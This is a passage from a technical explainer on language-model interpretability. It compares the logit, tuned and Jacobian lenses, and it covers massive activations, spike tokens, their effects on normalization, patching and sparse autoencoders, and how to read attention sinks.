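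*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It compares lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. On one prompt, the intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens gave fragments of words before 58% depth, then "Mars" followed by "red".

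When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant b_l from the tuned lens, its readings in the first third of the network became almost identical to those of the logit lens. The constant is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better score at these layers came from what the model tends to say in general.

This effect can be strong. In the three-token model from the previous section, the later layers turn "cat" into "sat" by adding (−2, 0). A lens that adds this constant returns "sat" for "cat", but also for the starting vectors of "sat" and "on". A simple control is to decode b_l on its own. If the top token is the same as the lens's, the reading may depend little on the input.

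### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose an alternative that involves no fitting. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, asks how a small change in the vector at layer l would change the final vectors. A Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit of change in coordinate j at layer l. The J-lens uses the average Jacobian:

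`J_l = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x_l(t)`

`J-lens(l) = W_U · norm(J_l x_l)`

The average runs over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Because it includes later positions, the lens also covers words the model may produce further on. If J_l is the identity, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Averaging across contexts separates what a vector generally leads the model to output from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along the "France" direction raises the score for "Paris" by 1 in the one text in ten that asks for a capital, and raises the score for "France" by 0.3 in the other nine. The average increases are 0.1 for "Paris" and 0.27 for "France". The lens therefore maps the "France" part of the vector mainly to "France", even on a prompt that asks for the capital.

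The tuned lens can use any correlation between the vector and the final prediction, while the J-lens uses only the effects that a change in the vector has on the rest of the network. Golden's matrices are exact but valid for one input only, whereas the J-lens uses a single approximate matrix per layer for all inputs.

This matrix's derivatives include the scale factors of the later norms only as averages, so the matrix can't adjust to an unusually long or short vector. It also has no constant term, so if every vector at a layer contains the same offset m, J_l m contributes to every reading unless the later layers cancel that direction.

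Several details of the calculation mattered little. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer before the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. Holding the attention patterns fixed gave similar results. A lens computed from only ten texts was better than the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps, and using more texts improved it only modestly.

### How well the J-lens finds intermediate steps

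Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked whether each concept was among a lens's top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two sets and substantially on four, including multilingual prompts and rhyme planning in poetry. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost none of the concepts on the two sets where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

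These tests favor the J-lens because they look for concepts other than the next token, while the tuned lens is trained to predict the next token. Interventions give a less one-sided comparison. On the multi-step reasoning prompts, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing either other lens's direction for it. Swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions, in all three sizes of Claude.

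The success of these exchanges depended heavily on the subject. For facts about countries, replacing one country with another led to the matching answer in 42 of 48 cases. For relations between numbers, the exchanges worked in none of 48 cases, although doubling the strength of the change often helped.

The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network it does worse than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because they built the lens to show something other than the next token.

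A token's absence from the top of the J-lens's list is weak evidence that the concept is absent. For example, a sentence in the past tense raised a tense classifier's score by about six standard deviations, yet "past" stayed far down the list. The lens also has no entry for concepts that need several tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". In the first third of the network, its readings are mostly noise.

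Gurnee and colleagues interpret the concepts the J-lens reveals as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness. Researchers can use the lens without accepting that comparison. A more serious problem is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude's embeddings are tied, or how much of the lens's advantage depends on that.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

In 2026, an independent tester computed J-lenses for GPT-2 small and medium and got the opposite result. The tester compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model finally predicted on 60 prompts. The J-lens beat the logit lens at 0 of 11 layers on the small model and 1 of 23 on the medium one, where the median ranks were nearly tied at 221 and 220.

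The code was probably not at fault. When J_l was the identity, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct measurements. The first run used only 30 texts, but a run with 150 gave almost the same result.

The choice of measure matters more. The GPT-2 result agrees with that of Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three at ranking the model's next token.

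The tester also checked the next five tokens, which is closer to what the J-lens should capture. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens, a factor of about 3,000 or more in probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was about 5 to 7 nats. This counts more heavily against the J-lens, but the tester didn't look for the unspoken steps of a reasoning problem, which are not the same as the words that follow in ordinary text.

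GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, because its embeddings are tied and its early layers are readable. This leaves the J-lens little to correct. Tied embeddings can explain why the J-lens didn't beat the logit lens, but not why it did worse. If no correction were needed, an ideal correction would be close to the identity, and the two lenses would perform about equally well. Instead, the J-lens's median ranks at early layers of GPT-2 small were in the thousands.

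Part of the cause seems to be the first few tokens of each text, where GPT-2 has extreme activations. When the tester left out the first 32 positions, the average of the median ranks at early layers improved from 8,320 to 408. The logit lens still did far better, with ranks between 1 and 43. Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out the first positions on Sonnet 4.5 and saw no meaningful improvement, so the averages may be more easily distorted in GPT-2. Size could also matter, because GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have the structure the lens is supposed to reveal.

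A fairer test would use an untied open-weight model such as Llama 3 8B and look for known intermediate steps with all three lenses. Gurnee and colleagues published code and prompts that such a test could use, and the website Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readings for open models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face's site, reproduces a small example on an open model. But individual examples can't show which lens is most reliable on average, and there still seems to be no systematic comparison on an untied open model.

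### Choosing between the three lenses

The J-lens needs far less text than the tuned lens, but more computation per text. It takes one backward pass for each coordinate of the residual stream, or 4,096 passes per text for a model the size of Llama 3 8B. Ten texts take about 41,000 passes and a thousand take about 4.1 million, though many passes can run at once and each covers every layer.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
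|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | the model's weights | a training run on about 66 million tokens | derivatives from 10 to 1,000 short texts |
| What it corrects | nothing | changes of basis, constant offsets, some outlier coordinates | the average change between this layer and the last |
| What it leaves uncorrected | all differences between this layer and the last | scale factors that vary by token | scale factors that vary by token, constant offsets |
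| What a reading supports | this vector would produce the token if the later layers added nothing | a linear map can predict from this vector that the model will produce the token | on average over many contexts, this vector makes the model more likely to produce the token now or later |
| What a reading doesn't support | that information is missing when the token makes no sense | that this layer has already worked out the answer | that the model will produce the token in this context |

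## Massive activations in the residual stream

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens have trouble with tokens whose residual vectors are far longer than those of other tokens. In many open-weight models, every text has at least one such token, usually the first. The extra length comes from massive activations in a few coordinates of the vector.

### The extreme values in Llama 2 7B

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B, they found the extreme values in only two of the stream's 4,096 coordinates (1415 and 2533), at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A short text therefore has at most four extreme values out of about 40,000 at any one layer. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

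Each model has massive activations at fixed coordinates, but the kinds of token where they appear differ between models. Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token. Mixtral 8x7B also has them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations are distinct from the outlier features that earlier research described, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. Llama 2 7B has ten outlier features, and its massive activations are at two other coordinates, 1415 and 2533.

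The extreme values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

### How a spike arises and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values through the network in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which later appeared at the ICML conference as *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*. They call the affected tokens spike tokens. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream, which carries them through the middle of the network. The middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. One or more late blocks then cancel the extreme values by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

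A block here is either an attention part or an MLP, so each layer has two, and even numbers are MLPs:

| Model | Blocks | Blocks that write the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 62 (layer 31) |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 (layer 4) | 78, 79 (layers 39, 40) |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | probably 4 (layer 2) | 64 (layer 32) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 (layers 4, 5) | 54, 55 (layers 27, 28) |
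| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 (layer 5) | 90, 92, 94, 95 (layers 45–48) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 (layer 7) | 70, 72 (layers 35, 36) |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 (layer 7) | 79 (layer 40) |

The early block for Llama 3 8B is inferred from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned Llama of the same size. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) located that model's spike in the MLP of the second layer.

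*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) provides evidence that residual connections help carry massive activations to later layers. In networks without these connections, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones.

### The MLP as an amplifier

The MLPs in these models are gated, which means that they multiply two functions of the same normalized input h:

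`MLP(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)`

SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. When z is large and positive, the output contains products of two linear functions of h, so it grows with the square of the input.

At the spike tokens of Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves the gate values almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that each output coordinate k is then approximately a quadratic form, with a symmetric matrix S_k that depends only on the weights:

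`output_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h`

For the spike coordinates, one eigenvalue λ_k of this matrix is far larger than the others. If s is its eigenvector, with length 1, and θ is the angle between s and h, the output is roughly:

`output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)² = λ_k · d · cos²θ`

The factor d, the number of coordinates, appears because the norm gives h a length of √d. (The paper's last step omits the squares.) An input with a cosine of 0.5 to s produces 625 times the output of one with a cosine of 0.02, so only a few tokens trigger a spike. The spike coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they spike together, in ratios set by their eigenvalues.

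The first token reliably reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In all seven models in the table, more than 98% of the vocabulary became spike tokens when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect.

Mao and colleagues dispute part of this account. They tested six models and found that SiLU left the gate values nearly unchanged only in Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity between the values before and after SiLU was 0.97 in that model, compared with 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trace the spike to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token of a random text, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude.

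To test this, they fed random vectors to the MLP. Moving a vector's largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. The output still grows with the square of the input here, even if SiLU doesn't pass the average gate value unchanged, because when one coordinate is large enough, SiLU either passes or blocks each neuron's gate value.

Their claim that this one coordinate controls the spike seems too strong, though. They also varied it at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upwards, including values typical of ordinary tokens. It fell only at values of −7.5 or lower, where it was 46%. The coordinate can therefore switch the mechanism off, but the token doesn't need a large positive value to attract attention.

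### What RMSNorm does to a spike token

Suppose the stream has 4,096 coordinates and every coordinate of an ordinary token is 1 or −1. A spike token is the same except for one coordinate of 1,000. RMSNorm without a gain treats them as follows:

| | Ordinary token | Spike token |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 1 | 15.7 |
| Spike coordinate after the norm | 1 or −1 | 63.9 |
| Other coordinates after the norm | 1 or −1 | 0.064 or −0.064 |
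| Spike coordinate's share of squared length | 0.02% | 99.6% |

A normalized coordinate can't exceed √4,096, or 64. Raising the spike to 10,000 would therefore barely change its normalized value, but would shrink the other normalized coordinates by another factor of ten.

The next layer therefore receives a vector that is close to zero almost everywhere and nearly the same for every spike token. Even if two spike tokens had unrelated values in all the near-zero coordinates, their cosine similarity would be 0.996. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 between the spike tokens of Llama 2 7B after the early block, though the tokens had differed before it.

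This also makes the keys of spike tokens nearly constant. In a typical head, they occupy only one or two dimensions. If the head's queries lie closer to these keys than to those of ordinary tokens, the spike token receives most of the attention and becomes an attention sink. In other heads, the queries lie about equally close to both kinds of key, and no sink forms.

### Lengths, angles and principal components

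*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that massive activations compress a text's vectors into fewer effective dimensions. In experiments on models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the compression and attention sinks appeared together when the first token's vector became extremely large. One token can account for much of the compression, but someone who measured only the compression might conclude that the middle layers summarize the text.

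In the worked example, a text of 100 tokens has one spike token, and the spike coordinate holds about 71% of the total variance, so the first principal component is essentially that coordinate. Averaging the 100 vectors to represent the whole text gives a vector with a value of about 10 in the spike coordinate and a magnitude of around 0.1 in each other coordinate. Two unrelated texts with the same spike therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, when it would be close to zero without the spike.

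Comparing only the first tokens of different prompts is even less informative. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several tasks. After layer 7, where the spike appears, the first token's vector had nearly the same length and direction whatever the input.

Some models also have a coordinate that is large at most tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) calls this a residual sink and reports one at coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B. Leaving out the spike tokens doesn't help with residual sinks. In the worked example, a value of 64 in the same coordinate of every token would give unrelated tokens a similarity of 0.5.

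### Logit-lens readings at spike tokens

The effect on the logit lens can be derived from the same arithmetic, though this is not a published measurement. At the example's spike token, the norm divides the ordinary coordinates by 15.7. If those coordinates would otherwise put one token 8 logits ahead of another, the lead shrinks to 0.5. A difference of 0.05 between the two tokens' output weights at the spike coordinate contributes 3.2 logits. The lens therefore returns much the same list of tokens at every spike token, mostly reflecting one column of the unembedding.

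If the unembedding almost ignores the spike coordinates, the lens gives a nearly even distribution instead. Shi and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that place the first token's contents in a "dark subspace" of directions that have little effect on the logits. Neither reading shows that the model has no prediction at that position, because the late blocks remove the spike before the final norm. In Llama 3 8B, the spike remains until the last MLP, so it affects every lens reading between the early block and the final layer.

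Readings at ordinary tokens escape this particular distortion, since the norm computes a separate scale factor for each token.

### Patching and mean ablation

Sun, Chen and colleagues removed the spikes from Llama 2 7B by setting the four values to zero in the layer where the spikes first appear, then let the later layers run normally. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did not worsen either result.

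Setting the four values to their averages over 100 texts also did no harm, leaving the perplexity at 5.47. The model therefore depends on the spikes but makes little use of their variation.

Mean ablation preserves the spike if it uses the coordinate's average over tokens of the same kind, but not if it uses the average over all tokens. With one spike of 1,000 in every 100 tokens, the average over all tokens is about 10, so the ablation removes 99% of the spike and should do nearly as much damage as zeroing it.

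Patching between two prompts can cause the same problem. In Llama 2 7B, if position 8 holds the first full stop in one prompt and an ordinary word in the other, patching the whole vector there removes or adds a massive activation. The answer may then change for reasons unrelated to the fact under study. The risk is small at the first token, because both prompts have almost the same vector there.

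Attribution patching errs in the opposite direction, by underestimating the spike's effect. In the worked example, replacing the 1,000 with 1 lowers the normalized spike coordinate from 63.9 to 1. The derivative at 1,000 predicts a fall of only 0.26, about 240 times too small, because the norm's output barely responds to small changes in such a large value. A researcher who screens components with attribution patching could therefore overlook the spike.

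### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to an understandable feature. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, so a very long vector affects the training loss far more than an ordinary one.

Training recipes differ in how they treat such tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, leaves out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on the raw vectors of all 128 tokens in each sequence. If one token had a spike as large as the one in the example, it would contribute about two thirds of the sequence's total squared vector length. The autoencoder could then achieve most of its improvement by learning a single direction.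 Leaving out special tokens isn't always enough, since Llama 2 7B would still have a spike at the first full stop.

Rescaling the data by one number doesn't solve the problem. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) divides every vector by the root mean square length of a sample. If one in every 100 tokens were a spike token, this divisor would be 1.86 times too large for ordinary tokens.

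The reported error can also be misleadingly low. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces the spike perfectly but loses 20% of the squared length of every ordinary token. Over all 100 tokens in the example, the calculated loss is only about 6%. None of the three recipes measures how much damage spikes do. A fair test would train the same autoencoder with and without the spike tokens and compare its error on ordinary tokens.

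### Remedies and what they discard

| Remedy | Where it works | What it discards or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the first position out of the statistics | models with spikes only at the first token | spikes at punctuation, and the first word if the text has no start token |
| Leave out all unusually long vectors | models with spikes at several tokens | anything else those tokens encode |
| Mask the spike coordinates | similarities, lengths and principal components | what ordinary tokens store in those coordinates |
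| Standardize each coordinate | coordinates that are large at many tokens | the relative sizes that the model itself uses |
| Hold spikes at their own average | patching and ablation | small differences in spike size between texts |

The first two remove tokens only from the analysis. The tokens have to stay in the model's input, because later tokens attend to them.

Standardizing subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the statistics include the spike token, the spike coordinate in the example has a standard deviation of about 100, compared with 1 elsewhere. The difference between 1 and −1 at ordinary tokens then shrinks from 2 to 0.02, so standardizing almost erases the coordinate at those tokens. Calculating the statistics without the spike tokens avoids this.

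Masking coordinates in a running model is riskier than masking them in saved activations. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked coordinates of the first token's input to attention in every layer from the spike onwards, choosing those with the largest norm gains. Masking 10% to 70% of all coordinates left accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, at about 54%. Masking all coordinates reduced it to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But masking the coordinates with the largest activations, the obvious choice for removing spikes, substantially reduced performance.

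### What changes when models train differently

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which some early position receives more than 30% of the attention on average, measured over 64 tokens.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
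|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm, 32 heads of dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output norm, with input norm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 32 heads of dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 32 heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
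| Loss on positions 1–256 only | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| Loss on positions 1,024–4,096 only | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss on positions 2,048–4,096 only | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| Attention output gated by the current vector, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Norm placement affects spikes much more than sinks. A norm on the block's output limits how much one block can add to the stream, so sandwich norm cuts the largest activation by 86% while the sink ratio hardly changes. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others, and the model that uses it has small spikes but even more sinks. The results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so a difference as small as 46.0% against 44.7% is weak evidence of a real effect.

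The version with output norms and normalized queries and keys (QK-norm) is close to the design of OLMo 2, which suggests that OLMo 2 should have much smaller spikes than Llama. Qwen3 combines QK-norm with ordinary pre-norm and has large spikes, so QK-norm alone doesn't prevent them.

Attention heads with a smaller dimension have fewer sinks, presumably because they have fewer dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the other keys. The accompanying reduction in the model's total attention capacity doesn't fully explain this, because a model with 512 heads of dimension 8 has the same total capacity as the baseline but a sink ratio of only 11%.

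Models with an ungated MLP, or with no MLPs at all, also developed spikes and sinks, so the type of MLP matters less than the amplifier account might suggest. Without MLPs, the largest activation was 637, and it built up over several layers instead of in one step.

Training models only on predictions far into the text sharply reduced sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words, by giving them somewhere to put attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. But the sink ratio covers only the first 64 tokens, where these models received no direct training signal, so the models might still use sinks later in the text. Their spikes also grew, in one case to ten times the baseline.

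### Why models produce spikes

Both Sun papers treat the spikes as implicit parameters. Like a bias, a spike token gives later layers essentially the same vector in every text. The zeroing and averaging experiments support this for trained models. They don't explain why training produces such large values, since a much smaller spike would also give a nearly constant vector after normalization.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in training. When many later tokens attend to the first token, their training signals flow back to it through the same attention weights. In pretrained models such as Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. A gradient that passes back through RMSNorm shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the vector there:

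`largest gradient amplification ≤ largest gain / rms(x)`

By this account, training lengthens the first token's vector because a longer vector protects the rest of the network from an oversized gradient. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models modified to weaken the gradients flowing back through short value vectors, which sink tokens usually have. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the median gradient ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The spikes became much smaller, but the sinks remained.

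The most convincing evidence comes from a control that changed only the gradients, not the forward computation. The model trained this way also had smaller spikes and kept substantial sinks. Chen and colleagues ran this control at 0.3 billion parameters, and their largest trained model had 1 billion. They don't rule out other influences, such as the optimizer. The model trained only on distant positions had fewer measured sinks but much larger spikes, which is hard to reconcile with their account unless it still had strong sinks beyond the first 64 tokens.

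Other explanations give the spikes a direct role in the forward pass. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that models use outliers to rescale everything else through normalization, much as confidence neurons do before the unembedding. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, also from ICML 2026, proposes that spikes and sinks together keep attention from mixing the tokens' contents too much.

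Shi and colleagues focus more on where spikes begin than on what they do. In Qwen3-4B, they trace the spikes to one layer, where the norm before the MLP amplifies the first token more than the others and the MLP then produces most of the spike. They report that spikes begin in a single layer across model families, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that two layers contribute in Qwen2.5 7B.

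The larger disagreement is about whether spikes cause sinks. Shi and colleagues describe sinks as a consequence of spikes, whereas Chen and colleagues say that sinks cause spikes during training. Sinks can form with only small spikes, as they did in the models trained with sandwich norm or DynamicTanh. But in a trained pre-norm model, the heads have learned to use the spike token's constant key, which would explain why Mao and colleagues could halve the attention to the first token by removing its spike.

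## Attention sinks and the reading of attention patterns

An attention map of a language model often shows a bright first column and very little else. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) cites descriptions of this pattern from as early as 2019, under names such as "null attention" and "no-op". If attention weight measured influence, the first token would be the most important one in almost every text.

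### Why softmax produces sinks

Each row of an attention map holds the weights from one query position. Softmax makes these weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. Even when nothing in the text matches the query, the head returns a weighted average of the values, which the model adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a head attends over 1,000 keys and none of them matches the query, so all have a score of 0. Each key gets a weight of 0.001, and the head writes the average of all 1,000 values. Now suppose the first token instead has a score of 10 and a value vector close to zero. It takes 96% of the attention, so the head writes almost nothing. When a matching key with a score of 14 appears, that key takes 98% and the first token drops to 2%. The head can thus nearly turn off its output when no key matches, without any component built for that purpose.

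*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains sinks as surplus attention that goes to the first token, whose value vector is near zero. The first token works as a sink because every later token can attend to it and its massive activations, described in the previous section, give it a nearly constant key.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual vector is much longer. Its key still produces a high attention score because the angle between it and the queries is small.

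If the first token's score advantage stays fixed, its share of the attention shrinks as the text grows. With 100,000 keys instead of 1,000, a first token with a score of 10 gets only 18% of the attention. Consistent with this, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that its measure of sinks tends to fall as texts get longer.

### How much attention the first token receives

Some published figures measure the average attention weight on the first token, while others measure the share of heads in which that average exceeds a threshold.

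Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the average attention weight on the first token in GPT-2 small, using texts of 40 tokens. They included only queries from the second half of each text, because early tokens have few others to attend to. If attention were uniform, that average would be 3.4%. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, also used the average weight on the first token, for a research model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Barbero and colleagues counted heads in three sizes of Llama 3.1.

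| Model | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | average weight on the first token, layers 4–11 of 12 | 56% | Ran-Milo and colleagues |
| Qwen research model, 15B | average weight on the first token, all layers | 47% | Qiu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | heads that put over 80% on the first token | 46% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | the same | 73% | Barbero and colleagues |
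| Llama 3.1 405B | the same | 78% | Barbero and colleagues |

The share of attention on the first token is easy to confuse with the share of heads that attend mostly to it. The introduction of Barbero and colleagues' paper describes the 405B figure as a share of attention, but the figure in the table is a share of heads. If 78% of heads put at least 80% of their attention on the first token, that token receives at least 62% of attention on average.

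A third measure is how often the first token gets the highest weight in a row or head, whatever the size of that weight. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a figure of 98% of heads for Llama and other common models. A head can meet this criterion with a first-token weight of 0.1 if the rest of its attention is spread thinly.

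### Weighting attention by the length of the value

Because a large weight on a short value contributes little, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed plotting the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In the notation used here:

`norm-weighted attention = A_ij · ‖W_O W_V norm(x_j)‖`

For example, suppose a head attends to a sink with a value length of 0.05 and to one other token with a value length of 1:

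| | Attention weight | Value length | Norm-weighted attention | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 31% |
| Other token | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 69% |

The other token contributes more than twice as much as the sink, even though the sink's raw attention weight is nine times as large.

The length should be measured after applying W_O, because a vector can be long inside the head and short once W_O has mapped it to the residual stream. This also puts all heads of a layer on the same scale. Rescaling each row to sum to one afterwards would remove that common scale, and idle heads would again look as active as the others.

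The sum of the norm-weighted values is an upper limit on the length of the head's output, so the output in the example can't be longer than 0.145. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses this limit to explain why attending to short values changes almost nothing. A head with a small sum is therefore nearly idle, but a head with a large sum may be too, because its weighted values can cancel. For example, the weighted values (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0) have lengths that add up to 0.6, but the vectors themselves add up to zero.

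Length also ignores what the vector is for. A researcher interested in one output token t can replace the length with the contribution to that token's logit, using the frozen scale factor s from direct logit attribution:

`contribution of j through this head = A_ij · (w_t · W_O W_V norm(x_j)) / s`

These numbers can be positive or negative, and they add up to the head's contribution to the logit, apart from biases. They cover only the direct path to the output, whereas norm-weighted attention also counts vectors that later layers use.

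### Removing the first column

A quicker fix is to delete the first column of the map and rescale each row so that the remaining weights sum to one:

`A′_ij = A_ij / (1 − A_i1)`

The rescaled map makes faint patterns visible, but it also hides whether the head was doing anything. These two rows look identical after the rescaling:

| | First token | "Paris" | "France" | "Paris" after rescaling | "France" after rescaling |
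|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly idle head | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Active head | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The active head passes on 45 times as much from "Paris" and "France" as the nearly idle one. A researcher who sees only the rescaled map could describe both as heads that look up capital cities. Printing the deleted weight next to each row prevents this mistake. Deleting the column without rescaling also works if all heads share one colour scale.

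Deleting the first column is riskier when the text has no start marker, because that column then belongs to a real word. Deletion also leaves sinks at other positions in place, and rescaling makes them even brighter.

### Idle heads

Both corrections assume that a sink is a place for unused attention. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an artificial language of 64 characters. Normally, each character depends only on the one before it. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the model must instead repeat the character before the trigger.

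Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on this language. At trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else, it attended to the start token, whose value vector was the shortest in the text, so the head was idle there. When the researchers disabled the MLP, the model still copied far better than chance, so the head performed the copying.

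Sinks and small value vectors reinforced each other during training, and checkpoints of OLMo 7B showed the same dynamics. Replacing softmax with ReLU removed the sink in the artificial task. ReLU weights don't have to sum to one and can all be zero, so this result suggests that softmax's normalization causes the sink.

Guo and colleagues also found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code and inactive on Wikipedia text. Barbero and colleagues describe a similar head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. That head is active when the preceding token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector in their example.

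Ablations also support the idle account. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and measured the effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Removing heads with strong sinks consistently made little difference. But this shows only that the heads were dispensable for MMLU. The Llama 2 head above, for example, might matter in a test on code even though it would look useless in a test on encyclopedia text.

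High attention by itself doesn't prove idleness. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, contrast idle heads with heads that use a sink to broadcast, meaning that they copy one vector to many positions. The two produce the same bright column. They differ in the sink's value, as a short derivation shows. Suppose the sink gets a weight of at least 1 − ε, no value is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. The other tokens can cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution, so:

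`length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)`

With a weight of 0.9, an output of at most 0.05 and V = 1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.17. If a head attends strongly to a sink and writes almost nothing, the sink's value vector must therefore be short. In a broadcasting head, the sink's value vector is of ordinary length, and the head writes nearly the same vector at every position.

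Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, a vision transformer. Setting the sink's value to zero had little effect for the idle kind and a clear effect for the broadcasting kind. They didn't test language models, and the result carries over to them only partly. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so it can't gather information from the rest of the text. A fixed start token could therefore broadcast at most a constant, which would act like a bias. A sink further into the text can gather information from the tokens before it.

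### Protection against over-mixing

Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers, the vectors of different tokens can become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that networks have so many idle heads because attention sinks slow this process.

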